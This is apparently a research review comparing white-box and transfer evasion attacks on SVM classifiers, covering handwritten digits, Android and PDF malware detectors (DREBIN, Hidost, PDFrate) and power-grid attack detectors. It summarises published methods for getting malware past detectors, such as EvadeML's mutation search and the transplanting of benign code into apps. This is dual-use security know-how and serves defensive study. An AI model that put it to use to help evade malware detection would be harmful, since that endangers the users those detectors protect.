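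The gap shrank again at large budgets. At ε = 5, every white-box attack on these SVMs reached 100%, and so did nearly every transfer attack from the other three SVM surrogates. The only exceptions were attacks from the linear surrogate with C = 100, which reached 58% to 83%.

### Checking the formula against these results

On a linear target, the formula predicts that a transfer attack with budget ε does as much damage as a white-box attack with budget ε·cos θ. Demontis and colleagues published both the cosines and the error rates, so the prediction is easy to check. These are some of the results for the linear SVM with C = 100:

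| Surrogate | Cosine | ε | ε·cos θ | Target's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, C = 100 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.14 | 9% |
| Linear, C = 100 | 0.14 | 2 | 0.28 | 27% |
| Linear, C = 0.01 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.32 | 28% |
| RBF, C = 100 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 | 63% |
| Linear, C = 0.01 | 0.32 | 2 | 0.64 | 80% |
| Linear, C = 100 | 0.14 | 5 | 0.70 | 83% |
| The target itself | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 96% |

The error rises steadily with ε·cos θ, and the results for logistic regression, ridge regression and neural-network surrogates lie close to the same curve. The other linear target, with C = 0.01, behaves the same way. A surrogate with a cosine of 0.35 caused 72% error at ε = 5, and one with a cosine of 0.88 caused 70% at ε = 2.

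On a linear SVM, the gap between white-box and black-box success therefore consists of the inputs whose distance from the boundary is between ε·cos θ and ε. A poor surrogate weakens the attack only slightly if few inputs lie in that range. This happens when, for nearly all inputs, the budget ε is either too small for both attacks to succeed or large enough that both do.

The prediction is less accurate for the RBF targets, where attacks with nearly equal ε·cos θ can differ by about 10 points. Demontis and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between the cosine and the ratio of transfer error to white-box error at ε = 1, across all the pairs of models they attacked using gradients.

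### Why strong regularization makes a better surrogate

The cosine between two SVMs with the same settings but different training images shows how much of the gradient comes from the particular sample:

- linear, C = 100: 0.14
- linear, C = 0.01: 0.88
- RBF, C = 100: 0.67
- RBF, C = 1: 0.87

Two linear SVMs with C = 100 label unaltered digits almost equally well, yet their weight vectors are about 82 degrees apart. With a large C, training adjusts the weights to get the last few difficult examples right, and those examples differ from one training sample to the next.

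A simple model accounts for the cosines between linear SVMs' weight vectors. It treats each weight vector as the sum of a part that every training sample would produce and random noise. With 784 features, the noise in two independently trained SVMs is nearly perpendicular, so the cosine between two SVMs with the same C is the common part's share of the squared length. That share is 14% for C = 100 and 88% for C = 0.01. For one SVM of each kind, the model predicts a cosine of √(0.14·0.88) ≈ 0.35. The measured values were 0.35 and 0.32, depending on which SVM was the surrogate.

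An attacker cannot reduce the noise in the target but can choose a surrogate that adds less. When the target is an SVM with C = 100, switching the surrogate from C = 100 to C = 0.01 therefore more than doubles the cosine, even though the surrogate's C no longer matches the target's.

Regularization thus makes a target harder to evade but, when applied to a surrogate, makes the attacks built on it more effective against other models. Demontis and colleagues tested the surrogate effect separately for each learning algorithm over the ten splits. The difference was significant at the 1% level for both linear and RBF SVMs on the digits and on Android malware.

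They tried only two values of C per kernel, so their results don't show how far an attacker should lower it. If C is tiny and the two classes are equally large, every multiplier αᵢ equals C, and a linear SVM's weights are proportional to the difference between the average malicious and the average benign example. Such a surrogate is stable but ignores how features occur together, much like the attack that subtracts the share of benign apps with a feature from the share of malicious ones. The best C is probably neither very small nor very large.

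### How much data does the attacker need?

Demontis and colleagues repeated the attacks with surrogates trained on 1,180 digit images, a fifth of the data. The table shows the error at ε = 2, averaged over all twelve targets.

| Surrogate | 5,900 images | 1,180 images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, C = 100 | 22% | 41% |
| Linear, C = 0.01 | 69% | 64% |
| RBF, C = 100 | 57% | 57% |
| RBF, C = 1 | 68% | 64% |

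The regularized surrogates lost only 4 or 5 points. Demontis and colleagues conclude that an attacker who has a small amount of similar data and knows almost nothing about the model can evade most of these classifiers.

The first row is odd because the surrogate got better with less data. The paper doesn't discuss this, but it is consistent with the role of noise. An SVM can separate 1,180 images with a wider margin than it can 5,900, so it needs less extreme weights even with C = 100. More data helps an attacker only if the surrogate is trained with suitable settings.

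### Android malware

The second experiment used DREBIN, a collection of about 120,000 harmless and 5,000 malicious Android apps. Each feature records whether an app has a particular property, such as a permission or a suspicious URL. Demontis and colleagues kept the 5,000 most informative of about a million features and trained target and surrogate models on 30,000 apps each. They set each detector to wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless apps, then tried to get 1,000 malicious apps past the detectors. The attacker could add up to 30 features to each app but remove none.

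The table gives the share of malware that evaded each SVM after ten additions.

| Target | No attack | White-box | Linear, C = 100 | Linear, C = 0.01 | RBF, C = 100 | RBF, C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, C = 100 | 13% | 100% | 83% | 65% | 69% | 63% |
| Linear, C = 0.01 | 12% | 56% | 15% | 38% | 18% | 36% |
| RBF, C = 100 | 5% | 73% | 12% | 29% | 21% | 31% |
| RBF, C = 1 | 8% | 34% | 10% | 24% | 13% | 27% |

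Strongly regularized surrogates again worked better against three of the four targets. The exception was the linear SVM with C = 100, against which a surrogate with the same settings did best. That surrogate's cosine with the target was 0.22, compared with 0.13 for the linear surrogate with C = 0.01, which partly explains the result. But the RBF surrogate with C = 1 had the highest cosine of the four, 0.29, and the lowest evasion rate.

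The cosine is a poorer guide here because the budget limits how many features the attacker can change. An attacker who can add ten features needs a surrogate that identifies the ten most useful ones, and its remaining weights hardly matter. The correlation between the cosine and the ratio of transfer to white-box evasion was 0.69 at ε = 5, compared with 0.91 on the digits. The noise model also fails here. It predicts a cosine of 0.38 between linear SVMs with C = 100 and C = 0.01, but the measured values were 0.13 and 0.17, so changing C must also have shifted weight systematically between features.

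With thirty additions, the gap between the surrogate and white-box attacks narrowed for the regularized targets. An attack built on a linear surrogate with C = 0.01 got 90% of malware past another SVM of the same kind, compared with 95% for the white-box attack. For RBF SVMs with C = 1, the figures were 67% and 75%. Training the surrogates on only 6,000 apps lowered these transfer rates by 2 points each. With ten additions, where the attacker has less room for error, the smaller training set lowered the rate by 6 points for the linear pair and 4 for the RBF pair.

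### How a surrogate attack can beat a white-box attack

When the target model's score is curved, a white-box search may end in a poor local optimum, and a surrogate attack can then do more damage. Demontis and colleagues explain that attacking a smoother surrogate may lead to a better optimum of the target's score.

In the earlier one-dimensional example, a surrogate with γ = 1 helps to evade a target with γ = 100. The two slopes have opposite signs at the starting point of −0.1, so the cosine is −1, the lowest possible value. As the formula predicts, the surrogate attack at first raises the target's score, which falls only beyond x = 0. An attacker who rejected surrogates with a low cosine would have rejected this useful one.

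In Demontis and colleagues' evasion experiments, by contrast, no surrogate attack on an SVM outperformed the white-box attack at the reported budgets. They used wide RBF kernels and started each search from two points, which made their white-box attacks less likely to get stuck.

### How the account has held up

Later research, mostly on neural networks, qualifies the advice to regularize the surrogate. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) call that advice "partly conflicting" with their own results. They varied the strength of adversarial training, which makes a model smoother. Surrogates trained against weak attacks transferred better than ordinary ones, but transfer declined again when the training attacks were strong. They attribute this decline to strong attacks moving the training images away from natural ones, which turns the surrogate's gradient away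 from the target's. An attacker therefore has to balance the surrogate's smoothness against how closely its gradient aligns with the target's.

Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, found the same peak in a test that varied only the training budget of one network design. Attacks from the ordinary surrogate fooled a different network on 41.2% of images. The success rate rose to 88.4% with a training budget of 0.5/255, then fell to 44.4% at 8/255.

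The best surrogate also depends on the target. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) attacked adversarially trained image classifiers, which kept 48.1% accuracy on average against attacks from ordinary surrogates but only 13.2% against attacks from adversarially trained ones. The difference was much smaller for ordinary targets, which kept 32.9% against ordinary surrogates and 26.6% against adversarially trained ones. However, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found no consistent relationship among 68 defended CIFAR-10 models between a surrogate's robustness and how well its attacks transferred. If transfer first rises and then falls with robustness, a simple correlation could easily fail to show that pattern.

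A surrogate must also have learned the task for attacks built on it to transfer well. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) traced an apparent difference in transfer between two kinds of model to how well the surrogate fitted the data. In one test, the surrogate was an RBF SVM.

Gradient agreement between surrogate and target does not fully explain how well an attack transfers. Jiang and Chen found that randomly resizing the image at each step, as many attacks on image classifiers do, lowered the success of one adversarially trained surrogate from 76.0% to 65.7%. Yet for surrogates of this type, resizing reduced the average agreement in sign between surrogate and target gradients at the unaltered image by only 0.0004. In a test on radar signals, *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026) compared two attacks over many steps, and the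 one with the higher cosine for most of the run transferred less well. The paper attributes this to sharp minima, where a small shift in the input undoes the attack. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) derives a guarantee that depends on finding a flat minimum and on limiting the difference between surrogates and target.

Optimizing an attack too far against the surrogate can also make it less effective against the target. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) attacked a random forest malware detector using a neural network as the surrogate. At a budget of 0.05, a single gradient step evaded the forest 32.1% of the time, while a many-step attack evaded it 27.8% of the time. This can't happen with a linear surrogate under an ℓ2 budget without feature limits, because every step points in the same direction. With an RBF surrogate,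 additional steps may follow curvature in the score that the target doesn't share.

Finally, some attacks transfer without any alignment. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, warn that a large change may fool many models simply by damaging the image, and they recommend testing with small budgets. But even a small change can exploit unrelated weaknesses. In the digit experiment, attacks at ε = 1 from every surrogate raised the error of random forests to between 43% and 54%, although a forest has no useful gradient to align with. Demontis and colleagues found a tree that checked whether one pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. This kind of explanation isn't necessary for the linear SVMs, because the cosine and the budget together predict the damage closely even at ε = 5.

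## How did white-box and black-box attacks compare on SVM malware detectors?

The surrogate attackers in the DREBIN tests knew the target's features and had plenty of similar apps to train on. Other experiments on malware detectors, published between 2013 and 2019, covered a wider range of attacker knowledge, from the full model to labels alone. They tested three SVMs: a PDF detector that counts keywords, an Android detector also called DREBIN, and Hidost, a PDF detector designed to resist evasion. Attackers who knew the features usually came close to the white-box result, but changes aimed at a different detector, or at none in particular, mostly failed.

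### A surrogate trained on 100 files

For their PDF experiment, Biggio and colleagues took 500 malicious files from Contagio, a public malware archive, and 500 benign files from the web. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the white-box attacker got almost every malicious file past the linear SVM by adding 5 to 10 keywords, whatever the value of C. RBF SVMs were harder to evade.

The surrogate attacker, who had 100 files and the target's labels for them, did only slightly worse. Surrogates trained on the true labels instead gave similar results, because the target classified nearly all of these files correctly.

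One likely reason for the small gap is that 5 to 10 copies of a single keyword are usually enough to evade a linear SVM. The surrogate therefore only has to identify one strongly benign keyword, rather than estimate about 100 weights accurately. Several keywords are suitable, and the attacks mostly added /Linearized, /OpenAction, /Comment, /Root and /PageLayout, which occur mainly in legitimate PDFs.

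The setup also favored the surrogate. Biggio and colleagues trained it on files from the test set, which also contained the malware under attack, so its training data may have included some of the files that the attacker later altered.

For the RBF SVM with γ = 1, the gap between white-box and black-box attacks depends on which white-box attack is used for comparison. Adding mimicry made gradient descent significantly stronger, so comparing a surrogate attack with plain gradient descent would understate how much an attacker gains from full knowledge of the classifier.

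In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov used SVM surrogates to attack PDFrate, an online detector. PDFrate uses a random forest, so the results don't measure a gap for SVMs, but they show how much a poor SVM surrogate can achieve. Šrndić and Laskov trained one RBF SVM on PDFrate's own training files and another on newer malware and different benign files. The second labelled only 61% of PDFrate's training files correctly, but attacks built on it still lowered PDFrate's median score for 100 malicious files from 100% to 34%, compared with 29% for attacks built on the first.

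The same gradient descent attacks with a mimicry term moved all 100 files far into the benign region of the SVMs themselves. Šrndić and Laskov conclude that evasion would very likely have been perfect if PDFrate had used the SVM. However, the second SVM had already labelled more than a quarter of the files benign before the attacks changed them.

### Eight attackers against DREBIN

The DREBIN detector is a linear SVM trained on the app collection of the same name. In *Quantifying the Impact of Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (2017), Abaid, Kaafar and Jha attacked a reconstruction of it. They defined eight attackers, one for each combination of knowing or not knowing the training data, the features and the learning algorithm.

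An attacker who lacked one of these used a substitute:

- for the training data, 3,862 benign apps from Google Play and 1,788 malicious apps that the researchers had withheld from the detector;
- for the features, only permissions and calls to system functions;
- for the algorithm, logistic regression, which is also linear.

Each attacker trained a model on the data available to them, then removed the features of an app that most strongly indicated malware and added those that most strongly indicated a benign app. In the more realistic tests, attackers could not remove permissions, hardware requirements or intents (the types of request that an app responds to), because an Android app has to declare them. The attacks started from 1,010 malicious apps that the detector had caught.

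| Attacker's knowledge | Evasion rate |
|---|---|
| Training data, with or without the features or algorithm | 100% |
| Features, with or without the algorithm | 100% |
| Algorithm only | 88% |
| None of the three | 88% |

Knowing the target's algorithm made little difference when the surrogate was logistic regression, because that model closely matches a linear SVM. A random forest was a much less effective surrogate.

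Knowing the features mattered more when attackers could only remove them. An attacker who knew only the training data evaded the detector with 45% of apps, while both attackers who knew the features but not the data exceeded 70%. Part of the drop from 100% evasion is due to attackers making half as many changes, since Abaid and colleagues compare removing n features with removing n and adding another n.

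The attacker who was assumed to know nothing still had considerable help. The substitute malware came from DREBIN's own collection, and the guessed features were a subset of the real ones. Abaid and colleagues also chose logistic regression after finding that, of several algorithms tested on DREBIN's data, its accuracy came closest to the SVM's. They acknowledge that a real attacker might have to guess features very different from the detector's.

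The evasion rates are also the highest that each attacker reached with any number of changes, so the gap may be larger when only a few changes are allowed. When Demontis and colleagues allowed ten additions on the same app collection, their white-box attack beat the attack from their best SVM surrogate by 7 to 42 points, depending on the target.

### Limiting the weights

*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* proposes Sec-SVM, a defense for DREBIN. Sec-SVM is trained like an ordinary soft-margin SVM, except that every weight must lie between a fixed lower and upper bound. The largest absolute weight averaged 2.5 in the ordinary SVM and 0.5 in Sec-SVM, so to lower the score by 5, an attacker must change at least two features against the ordinary SVM and at least ten against Sec-SVM.

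At a 1% false-positive rate, the white-box attack reduced the ordinary SVM's detection rate to 60% after two changes, but took fifteen to reduce Sec-SVM's to the same level. The paper calls this about a tenfold improvement, though the ratio is 7.5.

Sec-SVM was also more robust than the ordinary SVM when the attacker had only a surrogate model, trained on a separate set of 30,000 apps. A less informed attacker, who knew how often each feature occurs in benign and malicious apps but not the algorithm, was less effective than the white-box attacker. But with enough changes, this attacker could make malware's features almost indistinguishable from those of benign apps. No classifier that relies on those features can then separate the two, so knowing the weights matters less as the number of allowed changes grows.

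The paper also tested changes that weren't aimed at the detector, using malware processed with DexGuard, a commercial tool that makes code harder to reverse-engineer. Every classifier still detected at least 90% of the malware, including the ordinary SVM that missed 40% after two well-chosen changes. DREBIN relies heavily on declared properties and the names of system functions, and DexGuard leaves most of those properties and all of those names unchanged.

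Because of its protection, Sec-SVM detects slightly less unaltered malware than the ordinary SVM. Its bounds, chosen by validation, allow larger weights for suspicious features than for benign ones. An attacker therefore gains more from removing a suspicious feature than from adding a benign one, but removal is harder.

### Evading Hidost with scores

Hidost is an SVM with an RBF kernel. It represents a PDF by 6,087 features, each recording whether the file contains an object at a particular place in its structure, such as /Root/Pages. Its designers, Šrndić and Laskov, had reported an evasion rate of only 0.025%.

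Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, evaded it with all 500 malicious files they tried. Their method, EvadeML, needs Hidost's score for each submitted file but not its parameters. It works like selective breeding:

1. Make 48 variants of the malicious file by randomly deleting, inserting or replacing objects. The new objects come from benign PDFs.
2. Open each variant in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine, to check that it still behaves maliciously.
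3. Submit the variants to Hidost and favor those with the most benign scores. Replace any broken variants with the original or with an earlier variant that did well.
4. Change the selected variants again, and repeat for up to 20 generations or until one evades detection.

Each search tested at most about 960 variants. Some files needed a second search, which began with sequences of changes that had worked on other files. The experiment took about two days on one desktop computer, or five minutes per file.

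The sandbox check is stricter than a scan for malicious code. Xu and colleagues had found that a scanner could still recognize malicious code in a variant when the code no longer ran, so they ran each variant in Adobe Acrobat Reader 8.1.1 on Windows XP and compared the web addresses and hosts it tried to contact with those of the original.

In total, 2,859 variants evaded Hidost. Of these, 761 differed from the original only by added features, so Hidost was vulnerable even to attackers who could only add features. Hidost's designers had reported a low figure because the attack they tried was limited.

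The 100% applies only to malware that Hidost detected before any alteration, because Xu and colleagues excluded everything else. Hidost had detected just 502 of 1,384 working samples, so the other 882 would have evaded it without an attack.

### Evading Hidost with labels alone

An attacker who sees only "malicious" or "benign" can't tell which of two rejected files is closer to evading. In 2017, Dang, Huang and Chang, in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, found a way to measure progress without scores. Their method, EvadeHC, applies a long sequence of random changes to a file and notes two points:

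- m, the number of changes after which the malware stops working;
- r, the number of changes after which the detector accepts the file.

EvadeHC tries 20 sequences of random changes in each round and continues from the most promising files. It compares r, the number of changes needed before the detector accepts a file, with m, the number needed to break the malware. If r is smaller than m, the file evades detection after r changes while the malware still works. Otherwise, the gap between them measures how far the file is from evading detection with working malware. For one malicious file, the malware broke after 42 random changes on average, but Hidost accepted the file only after 60.

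The attacker can find r with a binary search instead of testing every file in a sequence, which takes about six queries for a sequence of 64 changes. This relies on the assumption that once the detector accepts a file, further random changes won't make it reject the file again. Dang and colleagues use the sandbox to find m.

EvadeHC also evaded Hidost with all 500 files. It needed as few as 427 queries to Hidost per file, compared with at least 1,131 for a random search that also used binary search. It needed at most 2,073 sandbox runs, while the random search averaged 11,500. It again averaged about five minutes per file, but this time on ten machines.

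Dang and colleagues then made Hidost stricter by lowering its threshold, which normally is zero, and allowed each attack at most 2,500 queries per file. The evasion rates were:

| Threshold | EvadeHC (labels) | EvadeML (scores) | Random search (labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| −0.50 | 86% | 72% | 57% |
| −0.75 | 62% | 50% | 8% |

EvadeHC, which uses only the detector's labels, did better at the two stricter thresholds than EvadeML, which uses its scores. As with the surrogate that outperformed plain descent on handwritten digits, the difference comes from the algorithms, since an attacker who sees scores could work out the labels and run EvadeHC too. Dang and colleagues suggest that EvadeHC makes fuller use of the sandbox and that a detector's score may be a poor guide to how close a file is to evading it. They also ran EvadeML without reusing changes that had worked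 on other files, which removed one of its advantages.

Neither study includes a white-box attack on Hidost. The black-box evasion rate was already 100% at the original threshold, so a white-box attack could not have raised it, but it might have needed far fewer changes. Random search tends to include unnecessary operations. The longest sequence EvadeML found contained 85 operations but altered only 23 features, and Xu and colleagues think a shorter one would probably have worked as well.

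### Files that evade a different detector

Xu and colleagues also ran EvadeML against PDFrate and submitted the files that evaded it to Hidost. This amounts to a transfer attack by someone who has access to one detector and wants to evade another. It worked for only 2 of the 500 original files (0.4%). When they attacked Hidost first, the files that evaded it also evaded PDFrate for 388 of the 500 (77.6%).

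PDFrate uses properties such as file size, the number of fonts and the positions of objects, while Hidost checks structural paths. Changing the properties PDFrate uses may leave the paths almost untouched, but changing the paths usually affects PDFrate's features too. A surrogate with the wrong features can therefore be nearly useless for planning an attack, even if it detects the same kind of malware very accurately.

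These transfer attempts could have been stronger. EvadeML stopped as soon as a file crossed PDFrate's threshold, which left little margin for evading a different detector.

### From feature vectors to working malware

The attacks on Hidost produced working files. Biggio and colleagues' PDF attack and the tests of Sec-SVM changed only the numbers that describe a file, assuming that an attacker could make matching changes to the file itself. Abaid and colleagues did the same, except that they also modified one real app from the DroidKungFu malware family. They hid 15 of its features, mostly by encoding the names of system functions and decoding them while the app runs, and their copy of DREBIN then labelled the app benign.

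Modifying a real file does not always produce the intended feature values. Šrndić and Laskov wanted to give one PDF an author field of length 0, but the field in the finished file had length 11 because other features they had changed specified which characters it should contain.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call such unplanned changes side-effect features. If the attacker wants the change δ and the side effects are η, a linear SVM gives the finished file the score

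g(x + δ + η) = g(x) + w·δ + w·η

Suppose an SVM gives a malicious app a score of 3, and a planned change should lower it to −1. If side effects of the change add 1.5, the score is 0.5 and the SVM still detects the app. Side effects can also help the attacker, and there is generally no way to calculate them in advance.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real evading file can exist only if there is also an evading feature vector within the corresponding limits, but such a vector doesn't guarantee that a real file exists. A white-box attack on feature vectors may therefore exaggerate the danger from real malware, as long as its limits allow every change an attacker could make in practice. If the limits are too tight, it can also miss real attacks. For example, researchers who assumed that PDF attackers could only add content ruled out the deletions that many of EvadeML's variants used.

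Pierazzi and colleagues also built a white-box attack on DREBIN that produces real apps by transplanting code from benign apps into malware. To add a chosen feature, the attack finds a place in a benign app where the code uses that feature. It then copies everything this code calls, together with the statements that prepare its inputs. The malware's own code stays in place, so the app keeps its malicious functions.

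The method evaded both DREBIN and Sec-SVM on a dataset of 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. It generated thousands of evading apps, taking a few minutes per app on average. Sec-SVM makes attackers change more features, but one piece of transplanted code can add several at once, so Pierazzi and colleagues argue that a limit on the number of changed features is less relevant for real apps. They ask instead whether the app still works, looks plausible to a human analyst and keeps its changes when a defender removes unused code.

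### Which results can be compared?

The experiments differ in what the attacker could change, how much, and whether the result was a working file:

| Experiment | Allowed changes | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF keywords | Additions | 50 keywords | Feature vectors |
| Eight attackers on DREBIN | Additions and some removals | Number of features | Feature vectors and one app |
| Sec-SVM | Additions and some removals | Number of features | Feature vectors |
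| EvadeML | Additions, deletions and replacements | 20 generations per search | Working PDFs |
| EvadeHC | Additions, deletions and replacements | None, or 2,500 queries | Working PDFs |
| Code transplants | Additions | App must work and look plausible | Real apps |

The PDF keyword experiment measures the gap most cleanly, because both attackers faced the same SVMs with the same files and budget. The gap was small in that experiment, and on DREBIN it was at most 12 points across the eight attackers once they could make enough changes. In both cases, the less informed attackers knew or guessed many of the right features and trained on data much like the target's.

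The largest difference, 0.4% against 100% on Hidost, is between two black-box attackers. One could query Hidost and the other could only query PDFrate, so the difference reflects access to the target detector, not knowledge of its parameters. DexGuard did poorly against DREBIN compared with the white-box attack, which also suggests a large gap. But part of that gap may arise because DexGuard altered the code in a fixed way, while the white-box attacker could choose any permitted features to change.

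Even the two Hidost studies attacked different models, though they used the same 500 malicious files. Xu and colleagues used the one Hidost's designers supplied, while Dang and colleagues trained a new one on files from Contagio. Only Dang and colleagues' tests, which ran both methods on the same model, allow a direct comparison of EvadeML and EvadeHC.

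## How can the choice of attack change a robustness claim?

The choice of attack can determine which classifier looks most robust, even when every attack targets the same trained classifiers. Md Rezwanul Islam and ASM Shihavuddin measured this effect in *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* for eight kinds of detector, two of them SVMs. One SVM kept 89% of its score under a transfer attack but only 2% under a white-box attack.

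### Two SVMs on a power grid

The data come from a laboratory power grid run by Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Each row holds 128 measurements and log entries, and the detector must classify the row as a cyberattack or a natural event. About 71% of the rows are attacks. Islam and Shihavuddin condensed each row to eight numbers and trained the SVMs on 2,000 rows.

One SVM has an ordinary RBF kernel. The other has a quantum kernel, which encodes each row as a state φ(x) of eight quantum bits and uses the overlap between two states as their similarity:

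k(x, xᵢ) = |⟨φ(x)|φ(xᵢ)⟩|²

The rest of this SVM is standard. Islam and Shihavuddin simulated the quantum computation on an ordinary computer, so they could differentiate the kernel and attack both SVMs with gradients.

They score the detectors by macro-F1. For a single class, the F1 score is

F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of rows correctly assigned to the class, FP the number wrongly assigned to it, and FN the number of its rows that the detector missed. Macro-F1 is the average of the two classes' F1 scores. A detector that guesses at random, with "attack" as its answer 71% of the time, scores 0.71 for attacks and 0.29 for natural events, so its macro-F1 is 0.50. Labelling every row an attack gives 0.83 and 0, for a macro-F1 of 0.415. A detector that gets every row wrong scores 0.

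Retention is the macro-F1 under attack divided by the macro-F1 without an attack. The budget is an ℓ∞ distance of 0.5σ, which means an attack can change each of a row's eight numbers by up to half of that number's standard deviation in the training data. The attacks alter natural rows as well as attack rows, so the scores also reflect false alarms.

| Test | Quantum-kernel SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|
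| No attack | 0.563 | 0.587 |
| Transfer from a neural network | 0.499 (retention 0.886) | 0.415 (retention 0.707) |
| Own white-box attack | 0.013 (retention 0.023) | 0.143 (retention 0.243) |
| Query attack using scores (Square) | 0.007 | 0.14 to 0.42 |
| Query attack using labels (HopSkipJump), median distance to an error | 3.41σ | 0.013σ, for 24% of rows |
| Labels changed by random noise of 0.5σ | 45% | 24% |

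The white-box and Square figures are the lowest scores at any tested budget up to 0.5σ. The RBF SVM's score under Square is between 0.143 and 0.415. It is at most 0.415 because Square made this SVM flag every natural row, and at least 0.143 because no attack brought the score below the white-box figure.

The quantum-kernel SVM was the most robust of all the detectors under transfer attacks, but it scored lower than the RBF SVM at every tested budget when each was attacked with its own white-box attack. The two SVMs and logistic regression ranked highest under transfer, when none of them had yet been tested against an attack built on its own gradients. Under such an attack, logistic regression's retention fell from 0.838 to 0.214.

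A poor surrogate explains little of this. The quantum-kernel SVM still kept 74% of its score when Islam and Shihavuddin built the transfer attack on a better-trained neural network, and 70% when they built it on the RBF SVM.

The white-box/black-box gap for the quantum-kernel SVM is about 0.49 if the black-box attacker uses transfer, and practically zero if the attacker uses Square. Square is a random search that uses the model's scores, but not its parameters, to keep only the changes that help. With about 600 queries per row, it cut the share of attacks that this SVM caught from 68% to 1%.

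### A score that was already near chance

The quantum-kernel SVM's retention of 0.886 sounds high because its score without an attack, 0.563, was only 0.063 above chance. The transfer attack removed all of that margin. Random guessing under attack would score 0.50, which is 89% of 0.563, so it would not have lowered the reported retention.

By this measure, a badly trained detector can look more robust than a better-trained one. The study's neural network labelled 96.6% of rows as attacks and scored 0.465, below chance, yet it kept 0.621 of that score under a white-box attack. Retraining it with more weight on natural events raised its score to 0.521 but reduced its retention to 0.076.

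Retention also doesn't show which errors the attack caused. Under white-box attacks at 0.5σ on 200 test rows, the quantum-kernel SVM caught 5% of attack rows and the RBF SVM caught 85%, while both flagged nearly all natural rows. Both SVMs would give an operator false alarms, but only the quantum-kernel SVM would miss most real attacks.

### A larger budget that did less damage

The RBF SVM's 85% has its own problem. An attacker with a budget of 0.5σ may use any smaller change, so the true worst case can't improve as the budget grows. These are the macro-F1 scores of both SVMs under white-box gradient descent, again on 200 rows:

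| Budget | Quantum-kernel SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.583 | 0.606 |
| 0.01σ | 0.264 | 0.348 |
| 0.05σ | 0.043 | 0.170 |
| 0.1σ | 0.024 | 0.163 |
| 0.2σ | 0.010 | 0.159 |
| 0.3σ | 0.019 | 0.203 |
| 0.5σ | 0.043 | 0.390 |
| 1σ | 0.125 | 0.413 |
| 2σ | 0.180 | 0.415 |

A tester who looked only at 0.5σ would report a retention of 0.685 for the RBF SVM instead of 0.243. The difference also matters for evasion, because with 71% attack rows, the SVM must miss at least about three quarters of the attacks to score 0.143.

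The attack's step size explains the rising scores. Each of its 20 steps changes every feature by a quarter of the budget. At a budget of 0.5σ, a full step moves the row by about 1.1 in ℓ2, while the RBF kernel, with γ = 4.19, has a width of about 0.7. A single step can therefore move the row so far from the support vectors that the search stalls and the constant b alone decides the label. That label is "attack" for nearly every row here, so the SVM's macro-F1 returns almost to 0.415. At 0.1σ, a full step is about 0.2 long, and the search can find the boundary.

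Islam and Shihavuddin report each white-box attack at its most damaging budget. A real attacker could do more damage by choosing the budget row by row. In a rerun on separate data files, doing so lowered the RBF SVM's score from 0.140 to 0.100 on one set of files and from 0.151 to 0.095 on another.

The same mistake can make narrow kernels look safe. Islam and Shihavuddin trained RBF SVMs with eight values of γ, and all eight had similar scores before the attack. At an attack budget of 2σ, the SVM with the narrower kernel (γ = 4.19) scored 0.415, while the one with γ = 0.0042 scored 0. At the budget that damaged each SVM most, all eight scored between 0 and about 0.14.

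The attacker's goal also affects the result. A second white-box attack pushed each row away from the support vectors instead of directly raising the quantum-kernel SVM's error. The score never fell below 0.441, even at 2σ, and 96% of rows received the same label. Both attackers had full knowledge of the model, but only the one who aimed for errors turned the SVM's correct answers into wrong ones.

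### An attack that missed what noise found

HopSkipJump uses only the model's predicted labels. It starts from a random input that the model labels differently from the original, then runs a binary search along the line between the two to find the decision boundary. It estimates the boundary's direction from further labels and moves closer to the original. The remaining distance is supposed to approximate the smallest change that causes an error.

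By this measure, the quantum-kernel SVM was the hardest detector to attack in nine of ten runs. Yet random noise of 0.5σ changed 45% of its labels, more than for any other detector. Each change proves that an input with a different label lies within 0.5σ of the original. Noise changed the label in at least two of three tries for 28 of 67 rows that the SVM labelled as attacks. HopSkipJump reported distances above 0.5σ for 22 to 27 of those 28 rows.

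A likely cause is that a line can cross the boundary more than once. For example, the label along a line might be "attack" up to a distance of 0.3, "natural" from 0.3 to 0.5, "attack" again up to 3 and "natural" beyond. A search that starts at 4 first tests the midpoint, 2, and finds "attack". It then searches only between 2 and 4 and reports a distance of 3, ten times the distance to the nearest crossing. EvadeHC's binary search on PDF files also depends on there being a single crossing. Along random lines within 0.5σ, Islam and Shihavuddin found more than one crossing 26% of the time for the quantum-kernel SVM and 17% for the RBF SVM. They didn't count crossings on the longer lines that HopSkipJump searched.

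More queries helped only partly. In new runs with about 10,900 queries per row instead of 600, the median distance over all rows fell from 2.70σ to 0.42σ, and the quantum-kernel SVM no longer looked the hardest to attack. Under the rule Islam and Shihavuddin had set in advance, the original result therefore counted as an artifact of too few queries. But HopSkipJump still gave distances above 0.5σ for 18 to 22 of the 28 rows. They made this row-by-row comparison after seeing the main result and describe it as exploratory.

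The HopSkipJump results also depended heavily on chance. The software library draws the attack's starting point without a fixed random seed, and the median for the quantum-kernel SVM ranged from 0.57σ to 4.99σ over ten runs. For the RBF SVM, the attack found no starting point for 76% of the rows, because every random input it tried received the same label as the row. The library returns such rows unchanged. The median of 0.013σ covers only the other 24%, nearly all of which the SVM had labelled natural, so it measures how easily an attacker can cause false alarms and is weak evidence about evasion.

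### Did the effects appear on other data?

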